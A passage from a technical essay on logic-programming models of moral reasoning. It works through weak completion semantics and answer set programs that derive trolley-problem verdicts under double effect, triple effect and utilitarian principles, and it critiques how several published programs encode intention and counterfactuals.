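Suppose we later learn that the trolley is too slow to kill. We add the fact `ab(kill) ← ⊤` without deleting anything. The merged definition is `ab(kill) ↔ ⊥ ∨ ⊤`, where ∨ means "or". Its right-hand side is true, so the fact overrides the assumption and the recursive clause can no longer apply `kill`.

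Dietz Saldanha and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler option of writing `normal(A')` in the recursive clause and adding the fact `normal(kill) ← ⊤`, because no later addition can override that fact. A single true alternative makes an "or" true, so if the modeller adds `normal(kill) ← ⊥`, the definition becomes `normal(kill) ↔ ⊤ ∨ ⊥` and `normal(kill)` is still true. The modeller would have to find and remove the original fact, which is more complex than adding a line. A default that later facts are meant to override therefore has to be a falsehood.

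### The operator Φ

A *model* of the weak completion is an interpretation that makes all its equivalences true. There can be several models. For example, the program `p ← q` has the weak completion `p ↔ q`, which is true if both atoms are true, both are false or both are unknown. Dietz Saldanha and Fandinno compare interpretations by how much knowledge they contain. One interpretation contains less than another if it leaves more atoms unknown and agrees with it on the rest. The *least model* is the model that contains the least knowledge, and in this example it leaves `p` and `q` unknown. A program's conclusions are the statements that are true in its least model.

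The operator Φ (phi) is the tool for computing this model. It takes an interpretation I and produces a new one by looking at the clauses for each atom:

- The atom becomes true if at least one of its clauses has a body that is true in I.
- It becomes false if it has at least one clause and the bodies of all its clauses are false in I.
- Otherwise it is unknown.

A clause with variables counts as the collection of all its instances, which we get by putting particular terms in place of the variables.

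An earlier operator, due to Melvin Fitting, makes every atom without clauses false and so corresponds to Clark's completion. Stenning and van Lambalgen required a false atom to have a clause but kept Fitting's logic, in which a rule is unknown when its head and body are both unknown. They mistakenly claimed that applying their operator until nothing changes always produces a model of the program. Carroline Kencana Ramli, then a master's student in Dresden, found a counterexample. For `p ← q`, the operator leaves both atoms unknown, so in Fitting's logic the rule is unknown and the interpretation is not a model. With Łukasiewicz's table, the rule is true and the claim holds.

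The trolley program also needs equations, because `t2 ∘ s` and `s ∘ t2` describe the same state. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues therefore define Φ on classes of atoms. If [A] is the class of all atoms that are equal to A under the equations, the new interpretation consists of two sets:

J⊤ = { [A] : some clause A ← Body has I(Body) = ⊤ }

J⊥ = { [A] : some clause has the head A, and I(Body) = ⊥ for every clause A′ ← Body with [A′] = [A] }

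The classes matter most when Φ assigns the value false. If Φ were applied to each way of writing a state separately, it could make one version false while a clause made another true.

### Both choices, step by step

We start from the empty interpretation and apply Φ until nothing changes. The first application makes every fact true, which covers the four descriptions of the trolley's actions and the starting facts for Hank's two options. It also makes `ab(downhill)` and `ab(kill)` false. The recursive clause adds nothing yet, because all its conditions were unknown in the empty interpretation.

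In the second application, the recursive clause needs an action whose preconditions are part of a state already derived. For `donothing`, that state is `t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2`. Of the four actions, only the version of `downhill` that requires `t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m` fits, and removing those preconditions from the state leaves the remainder `h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2`. There is never more than one possible remainder. *The Weak Completion Semantics* compares the procedure with a kindergarten puzzle in which children cross out the pieces of fruit they would give away and count the rest, but no one has tested whether adults reason about trolleys this way.

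The table lists the new states that each application adds, with the casualties after the semicolon:

| Application | `donothing` | `change` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2`; none | `t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2`; none |
| 2 | `t1 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2`; none | `t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2`; none |
| 3 | `t1 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h2`; `d` | `t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1`; `d` |
| 4 | `t1 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h2`; `d ∘ d` | nothing new |
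| 5 | nothing new | nothing new |

If Hank does nothing, the trolley reaches the main track in the second application and kills one person in each of the next two. The chain for `change`, already traced through the recursive clause, ends one application sooner.

The fifth application of Φ returns the interpretation it started from, so that interpretation is a *fixed point* of Φ. The fixed point contains four states for `donothing`, ending in two deaths, and three for `change`, ending in one death.

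### A broken switch

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues mention that a trolley might derail at a broken switch, but they do not work the case out. The following version is only an illustration. We add two clauses to the program:

```
ab(downhill) ← broken
broken       ← ⊥
```

The definition of `ab(downhill)` is now `⊥ ∨ broken`. While nobody has reported any damage, `broken` is false, and Φ reaches the same final states as before. This takes one more application of Φ because `ab(downhill)` can't get a truth value until `broken` has one.

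Suppose an inspector reports that the switch is broken, and we add `broken ← ⊤`. This fact overrides the assumption, so `ab(downhill)` becomes true and the recursive clause can no longer move the trolley. Only the two starting states remain, with the trolley on segment 0 and no casualties. If we had written neither line about `broken`, its truth value would be unknown and, as in the library example, the possibility of an exception would stop the program from concluding that the trolley moves.

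This version stops the trolley rather than derailing it. To model a derailment, the modeller would add an action `derail` with the clause `ab(derail) ← not broken`, which makes an intact switch the exception. The abnormality predicate takes only the name of an action, so it applies to every clause for that action. A broken switch therefore keeps the trolley off both tracks, and `ab(kill) ← ⊤` would save everybody in the scene. To spare only the man on the side track, the modeller would have to give the two `kill` clauses different names.

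### Does the computation always end?

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues prove that the weak completion of every program with equations has a least model, and that this model is the least fixed point of Φ, the one that contains the least knowledge. Hölldobler and Kencana Ramli had already proved both results for programs without equations.

The main idea of the proof is that Φ derives only what all models of the weak completion have in common. If a model agrees with everything Φ has derived so far, it also agrees with what Φ derives next. When Φ makes an atom true, the atom has a clause whose body is true, so the right-hand side of its definition is true in the model, and the atom is true there too. The same reasoning applies to atoms that Φ makes false. Φ starts from the empty interpretation, with which every model agrees, so every model agrees with everything Φ derives. When Φ reaches a fixed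 point, each atom has the same value as the right-hand side of its definition, so the fixed point is itself a model.

The theorems don't guarantee that Φ gets there in a finite number of steps. The authors give this counterexample:

```
q(a)    ← ⊤
q(s(X)) ← q(X)
p       ← not q(X)
```

We can read `a` as zero and `s(X)` as the number after X. The first application of Φ makes `q` true of 0, the second makes it true of 1, and so on. The atom `p` has a separate clause for each number, and it becomes false only when `q` is true of all of them. After any finite number of applications, `q` is still unknown for infinitely many numbers, so `p` is unknown too. Mathematicians write ω for the stage that collects the results of all the finite steps. At ω, `q` is true of every number, and one more application, at stage ω + 1, makes `p` false.

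A continuous operator reaches its least fixed point by stage ω, so this example proves that Φ is not continuous in general. The fluent calculus has the same problem. If we replace the numbers with multisets and let the second rule add another copy of a fluent each time, `p` again becomes false only at ω + 1.

Hank's program avoids this because its states cannot grow. The scene starts with six fluents, and every trolley action adds as many fluents as it removes, counting those for people who have died. Nine kinds of fluent form only 5,005 multisets with at most six members. If a modeller restricts the program to these, it has finitely many atoms. The paper proves that Φ is then continuous, so iterating Φ stops after finitely many steps. The modeller has to impose this restriction because the operator `∘` by itself generates expressions of any length. With five people on the main track, as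 in the usual version of the case, the limit would be nine fluents. Bert's change machine turns one dollar note into four quarters, which increases the number of fluents, so a modeller would have to cap the size of the states some other way.

### Outcomes that never happen

In Hank's program, changing the switch never leads to the deaths of the two people on the main track. One might expect the program to conclude that this outcome is false. We can check by hand with the atom

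```
causes(change, t1 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h2, d ∘ d)
```

For Φ to make it false, every instance of the recursive clause with this head must have a false body. One of these instances involves an imaginary version of `kill` that turns the whole starting state into this outcome in a single step. Its body has three conditions:

| Condition | Value |
|---|---|
| `action(t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2, 1, kill, t1 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h2, d ∘ d)` | unknown |
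| `causes(change, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2, 1)` | true |
| `not ab(kill)` | true |

The program contains no clause for this imaginary action, so under the weak completion it is unknown rather than false. The body takes the lowest of the three values, so it is unknown, and so is the outcome. Every other outcome that Φ doesn't reach is also unknown. With the broken switch, the man's death likewise becomes unknown rather than false.

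This is harmless when we only ask what Hank's choices lead to, but it is a problem when a rule depends on something *not* happening, for example on the trolley having no further effects, which makes a state final. *The Weak Completion Semantics* introduces a predicate `aa`, which is true of a state if some trolley action applies to it. For final states, `aa` is unknown, for the reason just given. Hölldobler therefore adds an operator `ctxt` that turns unknown into false, so a rule can identify final states with the condition `not ctxt aa(...)`.

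There is also a more direct remedy, which is to add one negative assumption that covers every possible action:

```
action(P1, P2, A, E1, E2) ← ⊥
```

The four existing facts would override the default for the actions that the trolley can perform, and the predicate would be false for all other actions. It would then be false that changing the switch leads to the deaths of the two people on the main track. This requires the modeller to adopt Clark's policy for this one predicate and to assume that the list of the trolley's actions is complete.

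## How does the program decide which choice is permissible?

The least model of Hank's program contains a chain of states for each of his options. The chain ends in two deaths if he does nothing and in one if he changes the switch. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues add two predicates to derive a verdict from these states. `prefer` compares the deaths that two options lead to, and `permissible` adds the conditions of a moral principle.

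### Fewer deaths

```
prefer(A1, A2) ←
    causes(A1, Z1, D1),
    causes(A2, Z2, D1 ∘ d ∘ D2),
    not ab_prefer(A1)

ab_prefer(change)    ← ⊥
ab_prefer(donothing) ← ⊥
```

`D1` stands for the casualties of option `A1`. The casualties of `A2` must include all of these, one more `d`, and possibly others, represented by `D2`. Matching one multiset inside another expresses "at least one more death" without arithmetic. `Z1` and `Z2` stand for everything else in the two states, so the positions of the trolley and the switch make no difference. The last condition allows for exceptions.

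In Hank's case, `D1` is `d` and the casualties of doing nothing are `d ∘ d`, so `D2` is empty and `prefer(change, donothing)` is true. This is enough for a utilitarian, but the authors require more because they take it as known that a purely utilitarian view is unacceptable when human lives are at stake. They give no argument for this, and say they do not want to make moral judgements themselves, only to let an agent reason about different moral views.

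### Would the two survive if the side track were empty?

Double effect allows the man's death only as a side effect, so Hank needs to know whether he would be using the man to save the other two. The authors have him ask whether he would still save them if nobody were on the side track, which is close to Thomson's test of letting the one person vanish. One additional fact is enough to run the test:

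```
causes(change, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2, 1)
```

It differs from the real starting fact only in having `c2` in place of `h2`. `downhill` moves the trolley to segment 2, where `kill` does not apply because there is no `h2`. The chain ends in the state `t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2` with no casualties. The paper prints `t0` instead of `t2` when it describes this result, a slip that Deckert and colleagues corrected. The permissibility clause asks for exactly this state:

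```
permissible(change) ←
    prefer(change, donothing),
    causes(change, t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2, 1),
    not ab_permissible(change)

ab_permissible(change) ← ⊥
```

All three conditions are true, so Hank may change the switch.

The clause captures only part of the doctrine of double effect. The counterfactual represents the requirement that the harm not be the means, and the comparison of deaths represents the proportionately grave reason. Nothing checks whether the act is acceptable in itself, although a modeller could use `ab_permissible` for that. The clause also compares changing the switch only with doing nothing, while plausible versions of double effect require agents to look for less harmful alternatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Hank could also pull an emergency brake and save everybody, the clause would still permit him to change the switch.

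Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, remove the harm instead of the victim. They count the harm as a means if the goal would have failed without it. In one example, a bomber attacks civilians to make the enemy end a war. In their program, the bombing kills civilians, the deaths cause terror, and the terror ends the war. To remove the deaths, they add a condition to the rule for civilian deaths and use a temporary fact to make that condition false. The rule stays in the program but no longer applies, so the war does not end, and the deaths count as a means. If the bomber instead attacks a military target and kills the same number of civilians nearby, the war would end even without those deaths, because the loss of the target ends it.

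Their program for the loop case contains the rule that the five are saved if the trolley hits the man, so the modeller has already written in most of what the test is supposed to determine. Hank's program has no such rule and must derive the two people's survival from how the trolley moves.

### The footbridge

In the footbridge program, a man named Ian stands on a bridge over segment 1 next to a heavy man, and two people are on segment 2. The fluent `b1` means that the heavy man is on the bridge, and `c1` that segment 1 is clear. Ian's options have these starting facts:

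```
causes(donothing, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ h2 ∘ h2 ∘ b1 ∘ c1, 1)
causes(throwdown, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ h2 ∘ h2, d)
```

The throw removes `b1` and `c1` and adds a `d`, so the man is dead before the trolley moves. Removing `c1` represents his body blocking the track.

The paper does not print the trolley's actions for this scene. The two `downhill` clauses from the bystander program don't fit, because they require a switch. With only those clauses, the trolley would stay on segment 0 and nobody would die if Ian did nothing. Two clauses of the following kind would fill the gap:

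```
downhill:  (t0 ∘ c0 ∘ c1, 1)  →  (t1 ∘ c0 ∘ c1, 1)
downhill:  (t1 ∘ c1, 1)       →  (t2 ∘ c1, 1)
```

Together with the existing `kill` clause for segment 2, they lead from `donothing` to two deaths. `throwdown` leads to one, so the comparison of deaths favours the throw. The authors block this conclusion with an abnormality:

```
ab_prefer(throwdown)               ← ⊥
ab_prefer(throwdown)               ← intentional_direct_kill(throwdown)
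intentional_direct_kill(throwdown) ← ⊤
```

The fact in the last line makes `ab_prefer(throwdown)` true, which overrides the assumption in the first line. The `prefer` clause now has a false condition whenever `throwdown` is its first argument, so `prefer(throwdown, donothing)` is false. Since permission requires a preference, `throwdown` is not permissible.

The exception applies whatever Ian's alternative to the throw is, so the throw would still not be preferable if there were a thousand people on the track. This matches traditional Catholic applications of double effect, in which the prohibition is absolute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It differs from secular versions that only require a stronger justification for a harm used as a means than for the same harm as a side effect.

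### The loop

For the loop case, in which a man named Ned stands at the switch, the paper prints neither starting facts nor trolley actions. One extra clause is enough to turn Hank's scene into a loop:

```
downhill:  (t2 ∘ c2, 1)  →  (t1 ∘ c2, 1)
```

If the side track is clear, the trolley runs on and reaches the main track from the other end. If the man is there, the trolley stops at his body, because `kill` removes `h2` but doesn't produce `c2`. No clause leads from segment 1 back to segment 2, so this version follows Otsuka's stipulation that a trolley on an empty main track would go straight on.

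Ned's options lead to the same numbers of deaths as Hank's, so changing the switch is again preferable. The counterfactual has a different result. With an empty side track, Φ adds these states for `change`:

| Application | State | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2` | none |
| 2 | `t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2` | none |
| 3 | `t1 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2` | none |
| 4 | `t1 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ c2` | `d` |
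| 5 | `t1 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ c2` | `d ∘ d` |

Without the man, Ned would not save the two people, so double effect forbids him to change the switch.

The authors read triple effect as a distinction between direct and indirect intentional killing. The man's death is not a direct effect of changing the switch, so they add:

```
ab_prefer(change)               ← intentional_direct_kill(change)
intentional_direct_kill(change) ← ⊥
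```

`ab_prefer(change)` stays false and the preference survives. For the final step the paper only mentions a "properly revised definition for permissibility". *The Weak Completion Semantics* prints one:

```
perm_triple(change) ←
    prefer(change, donothing),
    not intentional_direct_kill(change),
    not ab_perm_triple(change)

ab_perm_triple(change) ← ⊥
```

A check for direct killing replaces the counterfactual in the conditions. Strictly, the check is redundant, since a direct kill would already have blocked the preference.

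The authors' verdicts, with the condition that decides each of them, are as follows:

| Principle | Bystander | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | `change`: fewer deaths, and the two survive with an empty side track | no permission: the two die with an empty side track | no permission: direct kill |
| Triple effect | `change`: fewer deaths and no direct kill | `change`: fewer deaths and no direct kill | no permission: direct kill |
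| Utilitarian view | `change`: fewer deaths | `change`: fewer deaths | `throwdown`: fewer deaths |

No single set of rules produces every verdict in the table. For example, the program derives the utilitarian verdict on the footbridge case only if the modeller leaves out the exception for direct kills.

### A preference in both directions

Applying Φ by hand to the printed clauses reveals several problems that the 2018 paper does not discuss. One is that `causes` is true of every state in a chain, and the `prefer` clause does not require the states it compares to be final. Nobody has died in the starting state for `donothing`, while one person has died in the final state for `change`. These two states satisfy the clause with `D1` and `D2` both empty, so `prefer(donothing, change)` is true as well as `prefer(change, donothing)`. Even `prefer(change, change)` is true, because its chain starts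 with fewer deaths than it ends with.

The verdict on the bystander case doesn't change, since the permissibility clause uses the preference in only one direction. But suppose one person is on the main track and two are on the side track, so changing the switch kills two people and doing nothing kills one. The starting state for `change` still has no casualties, so `prefer(change, donothing)` is true. The person on the main track would also survive if the side track were empty. If we adjust the state in the permissibility clause to match the new scene, the program permits Hank to kill two people to save one.

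The loop case also goes wrong. The permissibility clause requires a state in which the trolley is on an empty segment 2 and everybody is alive. In the version of the loop given above, the trolley passes through this state in the second application of Φ, on its way round to the two people. This satisfies the condition, so under double effect the clause permits Ned to change the switch, contrary to the table.

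*The Weak Completion Semantics*, which renames `causes` to `ramify`, contains a repair. It picks out final states with the condition `not ctxt aa(...)`. With the older name, the new clause reads:

```
prefer(A1, A2) ←
    causes(A1, Z1, D1),
    not ctxt aa(A1, Z1, D1),
    causes(A2, Z2, D1 ∘ d ∘ D2),
    not ctxt aa(A2, Z2, D1 ∘ d ∘ D2),
    not ab_prefer(A1)
```

The comparison now includes only final states. The manuscript adds the same kind of condition to the permissibility clause. This also corrects the loop case, because the trolley can still move from an empty segment 2.

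A program that contains `ctxt` may have no least model, because `ctxt` turns unknown into false. With the single rule `p ← ctxt not p`, Φ switches `p` between false and true forever. The manuscript proves that Φ has a unique fixed point if the program is *acyclic*, which means that we can number the atoms so that the head of every rule has a higher number than anything in its body. Hank's program is not acyclic, because its recursive clause has instances in which an imaginary action turns a state into itself, so the same atom is both head and condition. Φ still reaches a fixed point because `aa` does not depend on `prefer` or `permissible`, so the chains of states settle first and the verdicts follow from them.

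If the modeller makes `action` false by default, `ctxt` is unnecessary. The clauses can then use a plain `not aa(...)`, and the theorem about least models applies again.

### Two scenes in one model

The permissibility clause uses both the comparison of actual outcomes and the imagined outcome, so the same program must contain the counterfactual fact and the facts about the real scene. `change` therefore has two final states, the real one with one death and the imagined one with none, and the `prefer` clause does not distinguish between them.

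In the bystander case, this does not change the result, because changing the switch is preferable either way. But in the scene with one person on the main track and two on the side track, it undoes the repair. The imagined final state has no casualties, while doing nothing ends in one death, so `prefer(change, donothing)` is true and the program again permits Hank to kill two people to save one.

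Hölldobler (2018), in *Ethical decision making under the weak completion semantics*, finds it somewhat surprising that the extended approach handles counterfactuals so straightforwardly. Adding the fact is simple, but keeping it separate from the real scene takes more work. *The Weak Completion Semantics* uses a stricter procedure for conditionals in general. To determine what would have happened if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, the procedure deletes the fact that Oswald shot and replaces it with the assumption that he did not. Because it replaces the clauses for an atom, it does not apply directly to Hank's program, where the man on the side track is a fluent inside a `causes` fact rather than an atom.

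A label for the scenario would solve the problem:

```
causes(real,  donothing, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2, 1)
causes(real,  change,    t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2, 1)
causes(empty, change,    t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ c2, 1)

final(W, A, Z, D) ← causes(W, A, Z, D), not aa(W, A, Z, D)

prefer(A1, A2) ←
    final(real, A1, Z1, D1),
    final(real, A2, Z2, D1 ∘ d ∘ D2),
    not ab_prefer(A1)

permissible(change) ←
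    prefer(change, donothing),
    final(empty, change, Z, 1),
    not ab_permissible(change)
```

The recursive clause copies the label `W` from its condition to its conclusion, as it already does with the agent's choice, and the clause for `aa` carries the label too. Preferences now depend only on the real scene. The condition `final(empty, change, Z, 1)` requires that nobody dies when the side track is empty, so the modeller no longer has to write out a complete state. If `action` is false by default, this version permits the switch in the bystander case and forbids it in the loop case and in the scene with two people on the side track.

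Pereira and Saptawijaya use time stamps to achieve a similar separation. In their prototype, QUALM, the facts hold at time 1 and the present is time 2. A supposition about the past takes effect at time 1.01, and cancelling it at time 1.02 restores the actual situation.

### Forbidden or merely unknown?

The paper's table uses a dash for cases in which the agent has no permission, but in the program a dash can correspond to either unknown or false. The paper's only clause for `permissible` is about `change`, so `permissible(throwdown)` is not the head of any rule and is unknown under the weak completion. It becomes false only if the modeller adds a matching clause for the throw, because the first condition of that clause, `prefer(throwdown, donothing)`, is false.

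The loop case can also come out as unknown. Suppose the modeller writes the trolley's actions so that it passes over an empty side track and reaches segment 1 in a single step. The trolley then never stands on an empty segment 2, so the state that the original permissibility clause requires does not occur. An outcome that Φ never reaches is unknown in the paper's semantics, so the counterfactual and `permissible(change)` are both unknown, although according to the paper the counterfactual will be false.

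Adding the assumption `permissible(change) ← ⊥` leaves `permissible(change)` unknown, because the completed definition joins this falsehood to the body of the existing clause with "or", and "false or unknown" is unknown. The modeller has to remove the unknown value where it arises, either with `ctxt` or by making `action` false by default. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this problem because they use the well-founded semantics, another three-valued reading of logic programs, in which an atom without rules is false.

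A cautious machine might refuse to act in either case, but the two values call for different reactions. If a verdict is unknown because information is missing, it makes sense to look for it, as with the car whose camera is blurred. In the loop case there is nothing to look for, because everything about the scene is known. The verdict is unknown only because the program doesn't state that its list of the trolley's actions is complete.

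### Is a direct effect an intended one?

On the footbridge, the modeller enters the intentional direct kill as a fact. The authors remark that one can derive it from the specification of the throw, because the man's death is among its direct effects. The predicate `causes` is not enough for this derivation, since it does not distinguish the starting facts from the states that follow. A separate predicate for starting facts would make it possible:

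```
causes(A, Z, D)            ← starts(A, Z, D)
intentional_direct_kill(A) ← starts(A, Z, d ∘ D)
starts(A, Z, D)            ← ⊥
```

The starting state for `throwdown` contains a `d`, so the program would classify the throw as a direct kill. The starting state for `change` contains no casualties, and the default in the last line makes a direct kill false for `change` instead of unknown.

The result still depends on how the modeller divides up the events. Ian's throw could just as well put a living man on the track:

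```
starts(throwdown, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ h1 ∘ h2 ∘ h2, 1)
```

If we add a clause that lets the trolley run onto an occupied segment 1, it kills the man there and goes no further. The final number of deaths is the same, and the description is closer to Thomson's, in which the trolley kills him. But his death is now a ramification, so there is no direct kill under the derived rule, and a triple-effect clause for `throwdown` would permit Ian to throw the man off the bridge. The verdict on the footbridge case, on which both doctrines agree, therefore depends on where the modeller writes `d`.

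Two further cases in *The Weak Completion Semantics* have the same weakness. In one, Ian makes the whole bridge collapse, and the man and the debris stop the trolley. The manuscript treats this killing as unintentional and permits it under both doctrines, although the collapse seems to cause the man's death as directly as the throw did. In the other, the agent has to push a man onto the looping side track as well as change the switch. The manuscript describes this as a direct intentional kill, although the push only puts the man on the track and the trolley kills him later. The manuscript gives no clauses for either case that would show how the program reaches its verdict.

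How directly an action causes a death also does not always show whether the agent intended it. A surgeon who removes the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman directly causes the death of the fetus, yet defenders of double effect regard this death as merely foreseen. A bomber who wants to terrorise the enemy intends to kill civilians, but they die only after the bombs have fallen and exploded, so a modeller could easily write their deaths as ramifications. The triple-effect clause would then permit the bombing whenever it led to fewer deaths than doing nothing. Kamm's principle does not permit it, because the bomber acts in order to kill civilians. Her distinction depends on the agent's reasons, whereas the program's depends on the position of a death in a chain of events.

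Pereira and Saptawijaya stay somewhat closer to Kamm. In the loop case, they ask whether the trolley hits the man only because somebody deliberately put him on the track. Nobody did, so they classify diverting the trolley as permissible under triple effect. If the agent has to push him there first, they classify the action as impermissible. This reason for the difference does not depend on how finely the modeller divides the killing. However, Liao questions whether Kamm's distinction fits the loop case and whether it has any moral significance.

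The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a different sense of "direct", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. On his account, agency is direct if the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and that involvement leads to their harm. The harm itself need not be useful or follow closely from what is useful. Throwing the man off the bridge would be direct no matter how many steps lay between the throw and his death. But a program would have to represent the agent's purpose to apply this definition, and Ian's program has no fluent or predicate for that.

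### What the authors still want to add

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their examples by hand. They would like an extension that automatically handles scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people how a self-driving car should choose between victims. They also want to look more closely at counterfactuals and at what counts as a minimal change to a scene.

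Their most ambitious aim is a general rule that permits an action if it does something good and nothing abnormal is known about it. This rule would replace the separate clauses for `change` and `throwdown`, but they would need to define "something good" and, they think, very likely "something bad" as well. In 2019, Deckert and colleagues still listed the rule as a goal and gave a direct intentional kill as an example of an abnormality. Hank's program counts only a `d` as bad and doesn't count anything as good, even the survival of the two people on the main track.

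## Can a program find out for itself that a death was a means?

Ian's program treats the throw from the footbridge as an intentional direct kill because the modeller has entered that as a fact. It would be more useful if the program could work out from the scene alone that the man's death was a means, since the modeller could then change the scene without first judging the new case. Berreby and colleagues wrote their 2015 program for this purpose, because they thought that in earlier programs the modeller had done the moral reasoning in advance.

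### Labelled killings

The earlier programs come from *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* by Pereira and Saptawijaya, which appeared in 2007. In prospective logic programming, an agent looks ahead to the consequences of its options before it chooses one. The options are *abducibles*, hypotheses that the solver may assume in order to see what follows from them. On the footbridge, the agent can shove a heavy object onto the track, and the central rules amount to the following:

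```
on_track(Thing)   ← consider(shove(Thing))
stop_train(Thing) ← heavy(Thing), on_track(Thing)
kill(1)           ← on_track(Thing), human(Thing)
kill(0)           ← on_track(Thing), inanimate_object(Thing)
end(save_men, i_kill(N))  ← stop_train(Thing), human(Thing), kill(N)
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← stop_train(Thing), inanimate_object(Thing), kill(N)
```

The labels `i_kill` and `ni_kill` stand for intentional and non-intentional killing. A constraint rules out every option that ends in an intentional killing, and the program then selects the remaining option with the fewest deaths. The agent can always watch the trolley go straight, which ends in five deaths.

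Pereira and Saptawijaya call this a preliminary attempt. Their ultimate aim is a toolkit in which users can write any moral rule they choose, both to understand human morality better and to equip autonomous agents, for example in health care. A longer version of the paper encodes the three standard cases and three more. In the man-in-front case, a heavy object on the side track will stop the trolley, but a man is standing in front of it. In the drop-man case, a switch drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and in the collapse-bridge case, it brings down the whole footbridge with a man on it. Under double effect, the programs forbid dropping the man and permit the other two actions, which matches the majority judgements John Mikhail reported. If both a rock and a man are next to Ian, the program selects shoving the rock.

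Berreby and colleagues object that such a program is "told" whether the outcome fits the moral rule. The conditions "a human stops the train and somebody dies" don't show that the killing is intentional, so the modeller could have attached either label to them. They add that every new case needs a new program, and that the rules state the link between an action and its results instead of deriving it from an account of causation.

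This is a fair description of the bystander program, which labels any death on the side track `ni_kill` without further conditions. It is less fair to the other five programs, whose labels depend on what stops the trolley. Nearly the same pair of rules gives the expected verdict on the footbridge, in the loop and in all three additional cases. The modeller has therefore supplied a rough theory of means, on which a killing is intentional if a human body stops the trolley. The theory is useless outside trolley cases, and it doesn't cover triple effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya write a separate loop program for that doctrine, with the outcomes `standing_hitting`, if the man was already on the side track, and `placing_hitting`, if the agent shoved him there. Only `placing_hitting` counts as an intentional killing. Here the modeller has clearly decided the question in advance. In *From Logic Programming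 to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira confirm that they modelled each case individually and that the definition of intentional killing depended on the case and the doctrine.

By the time the objection appeared in November 2015, the two had moved on to testing whether the goal would have failed without the harm. *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015) had presented that method in September. A later example from Saptawijaya and Pereira shows how much it improves matters. On a foggy day, an agent sees only part of a looping side track and takes it for a straight one. The program contains these rules, slightly shortened:

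```
saved ← straight, on_sidetrack(trolley)
saved ← loop, hit(trolley, X), heavy_enough(X)
straight ← foggy
loop     ← not foggy
```

While `foggy` is true, the five would be safe even if the trolley did not hit the man, so his death is a side effect and the agent may divert the trolley. When the fog lifts, the agent updates this one fact. Now the five would not be safe without the collision, so the same action is impermissible under double effect, and nobody had to relabel the killing. However, the second rule already states that on a loop the collision saves the five, and the 2015 program has no such rule.

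### Answer sets and a timeline

Berreby and colleagues use *answer set programming*. An answer set is a set of conclusions that supports itself. To test a candidate set, we delete every rule with a condition `not x` where `x` is in the set, remove the other `not` conditions, since the candidate satisfies them, and derive everything that follows from the remaining rules. If this gives us the candidate again, it is an answer set. The program

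```
p ← not q
q ← not p
```

has two answer sets, one containing only `p` and the other only `q`. The single rule `p ← not p` has none. If we assume `p`, we delete the only rule that could support it, and if we leave `p` out, the rule lets us derive it.

A program can thus describe several courses of events, with one answer set for each. A *constraint*, a rule without a head, eliminates every answer set in which its body is true. Anything not in an answer set counts as false, so the unknown values that caused problems in Hank's program cannot arise. The authors remark that simpler tools would have been enough for the trolley cases and that they chose answer sets with later extensions in mind.

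Their version of the event calculus numbers the moments in time 0, 1, 2 and so on. Four rules determine which fluents hold:

```
holds(F, 0)      ← initially(F)
holds(F, T+1)    ← initiates(E, F, T)
holds(F, T+1)    ← holds(F, T), not nonInertial(F), not clipped(F, T)
holds(neg(F), T) ← not holds(F, T)
```

The first two rules start fluents. The third, the rule of inertia, keeps a fluent true until an event ends, or clips, it. This rule doesn't apply to *non-inertial* fluents, which last for a single moment. The trolley's position is non-inertial because the trolley never spends more than one moment on a section of track.

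The authors' main addition to the calculus is the *automatic event*, which needs no decision by an agent:

```
occurs(E, T) ← automatic(E), possible(E, T), not overtaken(E, T)
```

An event is possible if none of its preconditions is missing, and it is overtaken if another possible event has priority over it. The trolley scene has two actions and two automatic events:

| Event | Preconditions | Effects |
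|---|---|---|
| `switch` (action) | trolley on `main(0)` | trolley on `side(0)` and off `main(0)` |
| `push` (action) | person on the bridge | person on a chosen section |
| `run` (automatic) | trolley on a section | trolley on the next section |
| `crash` (automatic) | trolley and a group of people on the same section | trolley off that section, group not alive |

Five people are on `main(4)`, one is on `side(3)`, and one is on a bridge over the main track. The trolley starts on `main(0)` and stops when it hits somebody, because `crash` has priority over `run`. Both actions are available in the same scene, so one program covers the bystander and footbridge cases. None of these facts involves intentions or permission. The moral rules are in a separate layer, which made it possible to add other theories later. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) lists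 act and rule utilitarianism among those that Berreby and colleagues had formalised by 2017.

### Consequences and preventions

The program connects events and fluents through a predicate called `consequence`:

```
consequence(E, F) ← occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), holds(F, T+1)
consequence(F, E) ← holds(F, T), precondition(F, E), occurs(E, T)
consequence(X, Z) ← consequence(X, Y), consequence(Y, Z)
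```

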